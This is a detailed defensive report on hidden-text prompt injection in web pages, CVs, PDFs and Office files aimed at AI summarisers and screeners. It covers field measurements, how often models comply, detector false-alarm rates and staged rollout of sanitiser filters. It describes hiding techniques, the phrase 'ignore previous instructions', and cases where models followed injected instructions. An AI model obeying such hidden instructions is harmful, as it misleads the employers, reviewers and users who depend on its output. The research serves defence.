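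One page in Unit 42's collection shows why counting techniques separately can mislead. The page, a scam advertisement for sunglasses, contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The scammer had hidden them in many different ways and labelled the methods in the page's code. A sanitiser that removed 23 of the 24 would score highly on this page, but the instruction would still reach the model. Flagging is easier, since catching any one attempt is enough to mark the page as suspicious. In most of the web study's cases, by contrast, several techniques hid the same piece of text, so removing it required only one successful filter. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an ad checker in use.

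### Hidden text in CVs

The web studies provide no weights for PDFs. The closest field evidence comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the original report of the résumé study mentioned in the introduction. The researchers examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, in two collections. One covered July 2024 to November 2025, and the other went back to 2019.

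Their main detector first used rules to find text in the PDF that was smaller than about four points, was close in colour to the background, or left almost no marks on an image of the page. A language model then judged whether each passage was a deliberate manipulation or an accident of formatting. The detector flagged 2,030 CVs, or 1.19% of the recent collection and 0.91% of the older one.

The count contains errors in both directions, although Zhang and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound. When they checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the detector's flags were correct. At that rate, roughly 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged CVs contained a real manipulation, or 0.9% of all the CVs. In a group of 62,029 CVs, a second detector, which compared the extracted text with images of the pages, found 41 real cases that the first had missed.

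Zhang and colleagues read 100 CVs that both detectors had cleared, looking for hidden text that both had missed, and found none. But the Wilson interval for zero out of 100 has an upper bound of 3.7%, about four times the rate they were trying to measure, so the sample is too small to show whether misses outnumber false alarms.

The hidden text gave an explicit instruction in only 9.5% of the flagged CVs in the recent collection and 4.3% in the older one, or about 139 CVs in total, one in 1,400 of all CVs. The other flagged CVs hid skills, work experience or passages copied from the job advertisement. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, probably to influence ordinary keyword searches.

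The trend is less clear than the noticeable increase over the past one to two years described in the paper's abstract. In the older collection, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back into the earlier range, to 0.67%, in the second half of 2025. But the number of affected CVs in the recent collection was still growing because more people were applying.

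The study gives an employer a good idea of how much hidden text to expect. It also tested PromptGuard, a wording classifier, which caught five of the 100 confirmed manipulations in a test set. The study counts only hidden text, so it cannot show how many applicants put an instruction in plain view. It also does not break down its cases by hiding technique, so a tester cannot use it to weight the PDF column of a results matrix.

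### Whether the web instructions worked

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the collected instructions. They took 100 different prompts, each with one of the pages it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in four forms. That gave 5,200 runs, and the researchers read every answer.

| Form of the page | Instruction followed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
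| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models (up to eight billion parameters) reading plain text followed 8% of the instructions, the highest rate. On the same text, the medium, large and closed-source groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that HTML helps a model because the markup shows that the text was hidden.

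Some of the low rates come from runs that failed because the page was too long for the model. This does not explain the whole difference, since leaving out those runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%. For the plain-text runs, stripping a page to its text should remove anything in a header or a comment, so some of the 100 instructions probably never reached the model. If so, the models followed more than 3.9% of the instructions they received.

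In six runs, the model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates are a reasonable guide to how a summariser handles the crude instructions now on the web, but not to how it handles hidden instructions written for a particular task. In a 2026 experiment described by Search Engine Journal, Torrielli and colleagues hid instructions in 100 real research papers and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to review them. Instructions to write a favourable review succeeded more than 98% of the time.

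### What the searches could not find

Google also searched Common Crawl and described the work in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). Its researchers looked for familiar injection phrases, had the Gemini model judge whether each one was out of place in the document, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions to keep AI agents away, and a small number of malicious attempts to steal data or delete files. They repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

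That figure shows an increase, but Google gives no counts. A rise from 50 cases to 66 could easily be chance, while a rise from 5,000 to 6,600 could not. Google also gives no breakdown by hiding technique, so the figure can't be used to weight the techniques. The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which suggested shared tools, but neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

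Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all searched for well-known phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, so their studies don't independently confirm that attacks are crude. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task, and conclude that defenders should look for that pattern first. But most of their search phrases express that idea, which nearly guaranteed the result. The search would have missed a hidden false price or a block of keywords.

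The CV study searched for hidden text regardless of its wording, and more than nine-tenths of what it found contained no instruction. Murray's real documents for PhantomLint do not show this because he collected them by searching for instruction phrases. A search by wording misses phrases that are unfamiliar, just as a search by hiding technique misses text hidden in unfamiliar ways.

A search by wording is the better of the two for deciding how much weight to give each hiding technique, because it can find a known phrase however the page displays it. It still fails when the technique changes the stored characters. The web study's table has no row for invisible characters or for fonts that show other letters, but because the search would miss both, this is weak evidence that nobody uses them. Unit 42 did find invisible and look-alike characters on the sunglasses page.

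The CV study's second step may also have missed one kind of payload. Zhang and colleagues found none of the payloads that researchers produce by automatic optimisation, which often look like meaningless strings, and they take this as a sign that real attackers use simpler methods. They may be right, but their language model had to classify text as either deliberate manipulation or a formatting accident, and it could easily have misclassified a meaningless string as an accident.

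Some attacks were outside the scope of every search. Common Crawl does not include pages behind a login or most social media, and a website can show an injection only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page. Search Engine Journal reports that Microsoft found 50 injection attempts by 31 companies in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instruction is in the link, so a filter that examines the document would never receive it.

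Counts also don't measure harm. The 13 attempts to extract secrets are less than 0.1% of the web study's cases, so a sanitiser that missed all 13 and caught everything else would have a weighted coverage above 99.9%. A company whose AI agent can read customer records might care more about those 13 than about the thousands of requests for random numbers. The company could multiply each weight by an estimate of the damage, but nobody has measured the damage, and the score would then depend mostly on the estimate.

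### Attackers who know the filter

A weighted figure describes people who had little reason to avoid the filter being scored, not an adaptive attacker, who knows the filter and changes the attack to get past it. The falling rate in the CV study shows how hard it is to detect such adaptation. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have become more cautious as employers have become more aware of the trick, but the rate would also fall if some applicants had switched to hiding text in ways that the detector doesn't catch.

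Other defences have done much worse against adaptive attackers than on fixed tests. Zhang and colleagues review StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to put the user's instructions above injected ones. Such training can protect a model well across a range of standard tasks, but later studies found that the two methods could fail against strong or adaptive attacks, or made the model less useful. Neither is a document filter, so a filter's performance may not drop by the same amount. Fixed tests of filters have the same weakness, though, because they contain only attacks written by people who had not seen the defence. Tests that withhold whole attack families from training are closer to adaptive attacks, but they still don't let the attacker respond to the defence.

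The programmer Simon Willison argues that a security filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He is right about an attacker with one valuable target, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can solve and then leave behind. But Willison's claim goes too far for crude injections scattered across the web. The people who write those are mostly not studying anyone's filter, and removing 89% of the hidden ones would spare a model a lot of bad input.

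A tester worried about such an attacker should ignore the weights and look at which techniques the filter misses. The sanitiser with 85% weighted coverage misses six of the ten techniques in the web study's table, and the attacker needs only one of those six.

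## False alarms and switching filters on in stages

A filter can catch every test file for the hiding technique it targets and still raise false alarms in use, because ordinary documents contain hidden text too. In *Invisible Ink*, a talk for the PDF Association, Wermelinger (2025) calls invisible content in PDFs "omnipresent" and gives metadata, scanned documents and accessibility features as examples.

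### Harmless hidden text

Scanning software makes a scanned page searchable by running OCR and placing the recognised words invisibly over the page image. OneOffTech points out that this layer can be transparent text, as can a watermark. Other scanning software leaves the letters unpainted. Both methods are on the lists of hiding techniques, so a filter that removed all transparent and unpainted text could delete every word of a scanned contract. The empty output would look like a dropout, even though the filter caused it.

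More general methods can have the same problem. One countermeasure that Wermelinger describes renders the page and removes any content that doesn't affect the image. This would also remove a scan's text layer, which is invisible. A safer filter would compare the hidden words with the words in the picture. In a legitimate scan they should roughly match, though OCR errors rule out an exact comparison.

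Screen readers rely on image descriptions as well as replacement text. When a chart is stored as a picture, its description may be the only text an extractor can return for it. In spreadsheets, people hide columns of working figures and sheets of lookup tables that the visible formulas use. A user who asks how a total was calculated may want the model to read those cells.

A company may also leave an accurate filter off because running OCR on every upload is too expensive. It could run a faster checker for specific techniques on every upload and use OCR only on the files the checker flags, but files that use a technique the checker misses would then never reach OCR.

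### How often ordinary Office files trigger a rule

Liu and colleagues measured how often their 21 Office mechanisms occur in ordinary files. They wrote one rule per mechanism and confirmed that each rule fired on their own test files. They then ran the rules on 2,000 Excel workbooks and 2,000 Word documents drawn at random from public collections, and on 263 PowerPoint files from government portals and research repositories.

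| Share of ordinary files in that format | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 6 | The study's text gives only a combined list for these two rows: |
| Under 2% | 10 | hidden sheets, hidden rows, false stored formula results, values under merged cells |
| 2.75% to 16.5% | 5 | Worksheet headers, hidden columns, fallback content for older software, links with a text label, image descriptions |

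In total, 748 of the 4,263 files (17.5%) triggered at least one rule. This overall rate depends on how many files of each format the researchers chose to sample, so it doesn't estimate the rate for Office files in general.

Most extractors do not return text hidden by four of the five common mechanisms, so an application that uses one of these extractors gains nothing from filtering for those four. Hidden columns are the difficult case, because all eight Excel extractors returned their contents and people often hide columns in ordinary work.

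Text marked as hidden in Word and text boxes placed off the page both belong to the rarer group of 16. Liu and colleagues propose raising an alert on rare features, which could work for this group.

A mechanism missing from the sample may still occur in practice. By the rule of three, finding none in 2,000 files puts the rate below about 0.15%. For the single PowerPoint mechanism, finding none in 263 files would only put the rate below 1.1%. A rate just under 2% may still be too high for a useful alarm if attacks are much rarer.

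### Why most alarms can be false

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. It depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the detector:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of documents with an injection, r is the recall (the share of injected documents that the detector catches), and f is the share of harmless documents that it flags.

The hybrid detector that Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained on CrackedPDFs caught 99.8% of the injected test files and flagged 4.0% of the harmless ones. If a company received 10,000 documents and 1% contained an injection, close to the rate of hidden manipulation in the CV study, the detector would catch nearly all 100 injected documents and flag 397 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 100 of its 497 alarms, or one in five, would be real.

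If a reviewer needs two minutes per alarm, checking all 497 takes nearly 17 hours, including 13 on harmless documents. The benchmark results don't reflect this workload because a third of the test files contain an injection. On that mix, 93% of the detector's alarms were real.

PhantomLint flagged only 3 of 3,257 conference papers, or 0.09%. The next table shows how much this difference matters. It assumes 99.8% recall for both detectors to isolate the effect of false alarms.

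| Share of documents with an injection | Real alarms at a 4.0% false-alarm rate | Real alarms at a 0.09% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 93% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 73% | 99% |
| 1% | 20% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 52% |

The 92% precision is uncertain because the 95% interval for PhantomLint's false-alarm rate runs from about 0.03% to 0.27%. When 1% of documents contain an injection, that range gives a precision of 97% to 79%. Precision also depends on what counts as an injection. PhantomLint looks for wording that resembles an instruction, but only about one CV in 1,400 contained an explicit hidden instruction. If PhantomLint caught every injection at that rate, about 43% of its alarms would be real.

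These figures do not show that PhantomLint is the better detector, because the harmless files were different. Murray used real papers, while half of the harmless CrackedPDFs test files were matched to injected ones, and that half produced nearly all the false alarms. If a company's documents all resembled the matched files, the hybrid's false-alarm rate would be about 8%, and one alarm in nine would be real at a 1% injection rate. If they all resembled the other half, the false-alarm rate would be 0.1% or less, and at least nine in ten alarms would be real at the same injection rate. A company therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own documents.

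Several filters together raise more false alarms than any one of them. Eight filters that each flag 0.1% of harmless files would together flag 0.8% if they all flagged different files. All 21 Office rules together flag 17.5% of harmless files, so if 1% of files contain an attack, only about one alarm in 18 would be real. A limit on false alarms should therefore apply to the whole sanitiser, with a smaller allowance for each filter.

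### Five rollout stages

A developer can limit the damage from false alarms by putting a filter into use in rollout stages. There seems to be no agreed standard for moving a document filter from one stage to the next, so the requirements below are a proposal.

| Stage | What happens to the document | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Nothing | The filter catches test files for the main variants of the technique, and their canaries come through when it is off |
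| Logging only | It passes unchanged, and the filter records what it would have flagged | People have checked the recorded alarms on ordinary documents, and there are few enough for reviewers to handle |
| Flagging for review | It carries a warning that a person or program must act on | The false-alarm rate is below a stated limit, and removal takes out the whole payload without damaging the text around it |
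| Removing on request | The filter removes text if the user has turned it on | A large and varied set of harmless files has produced no false alarms, and answers about harmless documents are no worse with the filter on |
| Removing by default | The filter removes text unless the user has turned it off | To stay at this stage, it must pass the same tests after each relevant change |

Removal needs stronger evidence than flagging because its errors are harder to notice. If a filter flags a harmless hidden column, a reviewer can look at it and dismiss the alarm, but if the filter deletes the column, the model answers without it and the user may never learn that anything was missing. Removal also has to take out the whole payload, which PhantomLint's word-by-word comparison may not do.

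Logging on real documents measures false alarms but not misses, because reviewers see only the documents that the filter recorded. The developer still needs injected test files at every stage to measure misses. The log may contain private text from users' documents, which is a reason to store short excerpts and delete them after review.

Some filters should never reach the last stage, removal. A filter that removed every hidden column would damage too many ordinary spreadsheets, however reliably it found the columns. Flagging may be the right permanent setting for such a filter, though a company that receives only one kind of form, and knows the form has no hidden columns, could still choose removal.

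### Three thousand harmless files

Suppose a filter may remove content by default only if its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run it on about 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 harmless files without a false alarm to show that it meets this limit.

Supporting a claim that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 files if the filter raises one false alarm, and about 7,750 if it raises three. PhantomLint raised three in 3,257 papers. Its observed rate is 0.09%, but that does not support the claim because the confidence interval still includes rates well above 0.1%.

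A busy service might collect 3,000 documents in minutes. An office that receives ten PDFs each working day would need 300 working days, so it would probably have to rely on someone else's tests or keep its filters at the flagging stage. The developer can test every filter on the same 3,000 documents. If all the filters run together and none raises a false alarm, the 0.1% limit applies to the whole sanitiser.

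The files also have to be varied. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 are scans, and the filter wrongly deletes text from 5% of scans but never from other documents. The test then has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of producing no false alarms. The claim of less than 0.1% would be true for this mixture, where the overall rate is 0.05%, but a law firm whose archive consists of scans would lose text from one document in 20. The tester should therefore set a separate limit for each important kind of document, such as scans, accessible PDFs and files in other alphabets, and collect enough files of each kind to check its limit.

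### OpenDataLoader's default settings

OpenDataLoader went straight to the last stage with its documented filters. A README from late 2025 states that its safety filtering is on by default and lists four filters that a user can switch off:

| Name in the settings | Target |
|---|---|
| `hidden-text` | Text hidden on the page, such as transparent text |
| `off-page` | Text outside the page |
| `tiny` | Text too small to read |
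| `hidden-ocg` | Text in hidden layers, which PDF calls optional content groups |

A user can disable one or more of the four filters by listing their names in the `content_safety_off` option in Python or after `--content-safety-off` on the command line. The value `all` disables every filter. LangChain's documentation gives the same names for its OpenDataLoader add-on. The option defaults to `None`, which leaves all the filters on.

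According to OpenDataLoader's current README, the separate `--sanitize` option replaces personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, and is off by default. It has no stated role in stopping prompt injection, and using or omitting it does not turn the hidden-text filters on or off.

In *Stopping Hidden Threats*, a blog post promoting the project, Julia advises users to disable the filters only when they fully trust a document's source. The type of document also matters. If a hidden-text filter removes OCR layers, a trusted archive of scans may be the worst place to run it. In Liu and Ming's tests, OpenDataLoader let unpainted text through, so its filter may leave the OCR layers in many scans intact. The developers may have let this text through deliberately to avoid damaging scans, but the README does not explain it.

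Julia also writes that the software "strips or flags" invisible content, but the options in the late-2025 README let a user turn a filter off, not make it flag text instead of removing it. A user who wants a logging stage has to extract each file twice, with a filter on and with it off, and compare the results. Elysia Tools' *PDF Prompt Injection Scanner* does this. Its checkboxes match OpenDataLoader's four filters, and its report shows text that appears only when a filter is off. Text that the filter misses appears in both runs, so a file can still contain hidden injections when the report shows nothing.

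The current README marks prompt-injection filtering as supported but doesn't give a separate status for each filter. The roadmap lists a commercial document-analysis service and a tool for checking PDF structure tags, but no new safety filter. The late-2025 README listed regular, public adversarial benchmarks for 2026, but the current roadmap does not. The project's published benchmark scores cover reading order, tables, headings and speed, but not the false-alarm rate of the filters that are already on.

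LlamaParse, a commercial parser from LlamaIndex, seems to remove hidden text only when the user asks it to. LlamaIndex's *Ignore Options* describes a setting, `ignore_hidden_text`, that covers white text on a white background and text marked as hidden. The example request sets it to true, which would be unnecessary if it were on by default. A test of LlamaParse should record whether the setting was on.

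### Rule statuses, paranoia levels and report-only policies

Other areas of computer security have established ways to introduce rules that may raise false alarms. Sigma, an open format for rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack, defines five statuses for rules. An experimental rule has not been tested outside a laboratory and may raise many false alarms. A test rule has shown no obvious false alarms on a limited set of systems, and a stable rule has shown none in several environments over a long period. A deprecated rule has been replaced by another rule, and an unsupported rule does not work in its current form.

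A document sanitiser needs both Sigma's statuses, which describe the evidence for a rule, and the rollout stages, which describe what the rule does to a document, because a developer can switch on an experimental filter by default or leave a stable one off. Whoever assigns a Sigma status also has to judge what counts as "obvious" or a "long period". A sanitiser's documentation could be more precise by giving the number and kinds of harmless files used to assign each status.

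The OWASP Core Rule Set is a free collection of rules for web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website and can block suspicious ones. It sorts its rules into four paranoia levels. Level 1 is the default and should cause few false alarms. Higher levels add stricter rules, which catch more attacks but also block more legitimate requests unless the site's owner adjusts them. Even an established, well-tested rule can belong at a high level. For documents, a filter for hidden columns might always belong there because so many harmless spreadsheets contain them.

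The Core Rule Set can also use one paranoia level for blocking and a higher one for detection. A site might block requests with the level 1 rules and only log matches at level 2. The owner can then see what the stricter setting would have blocked and fix false alarms before turning it on. A sanitiser could similarly remove text of zero size and only log text that is very small.

A content security policy specifies where a browser may load a web page's scripts, images and other resources from. In report-only mode, the browser reports anything that would break the policy but still loads it. A website can send two policies at once, one that the browser enforces and a stricter one that it only reports on. Report-only mode closely resembles the logging stage, because the site's owner learns what would break on real pages without breaking them. The reports cover only the pages that people visit,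 so a form used once a year may break months after the owner starts enforcing the policy. Document filters have the same difficulty with annual reports and tax forms.

### Three figures for 20 techniques

A sanitiser's coverage figure also depends on which rollout stages count as coverage. In an invented example with 20 hiding techniques, the developers have written filters for 14. Eleven of those filters have caught their technique in a test, and eight of the 11 are on by default.

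| What the figure counts | Techniques | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| A filter exists | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| The filter has passed a test | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| The filter has passed a test and is on by default | 8 of 20 | 40% |

The 40% figure applies to users who install the sanitiser and keep its default settings. Users who turn on the other three tested filters can expect 55%, but should first check those filters' false-alarm rates. The 70% figure measures how much code the developers have written. It may help them plan, but it includes three filters that nobody has shown to work.

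The example holds only if every default filter has passed a test. If two of the eight had not, only six of the 20 techniques, or 30%, would be covered by a tested default filter. A default filter that only writes to a log should not count either.

A product page could list OpenDataLoader as covering 100% of Liu and Ming's hidden-text gaps if it matched filters to techniques by name, but OpenDataLoader's measured coverage was 27%.

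### Repeating tests when an extractor changes

A filter's test result applies only to the extractor it was tested with. When an update made pandoc return off-page text boxes from Word files, a sanitiser with no off-page filter would have started letting that hidden text through, even though the sanitiser itself hadn't changed. Liu and colleagues warn that updating a loader to recover more text can also expose the model to more hidden text.

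The false-alarm rate can also change. Links with a text label are among the five common mechanisms in ordinary Office files, and pandoc includes their addresses in Markdown output but not in plain text. Switching from plain text to Markdown could therefore give a filter thousands of harmless addresses to check, so the tester has to rerun the harmless files along with the injected ones.

Updating only the model may matter less, for Office files as well as PDFs. Liu and colleagues sent 210 Office files to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 through the same OpenAI file service, ten times each, and the same mechanisms worked on both. Three Claude models that shared one set of extraction tools also exposed the same 16 of the 21 mechanisms.

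Users of a commercial service may not learn when its extractor changes. Liu and colleagues suggest regularly running a fixed set of test files, since a new pattern of exposures would reveal the change without access to the service's software. One run per file may miss an exposure, since three mechanisms reached GPT-5.5's answers in only 4% to 6% of runs. When the researchers asked the model to return the document text word for word, the false value again appeared in only a small fraction of runs, while the text around it stayed the same. They suspect that the service's file handling varied. A tester would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of detecting an exposure that occurs in 5% of runs.
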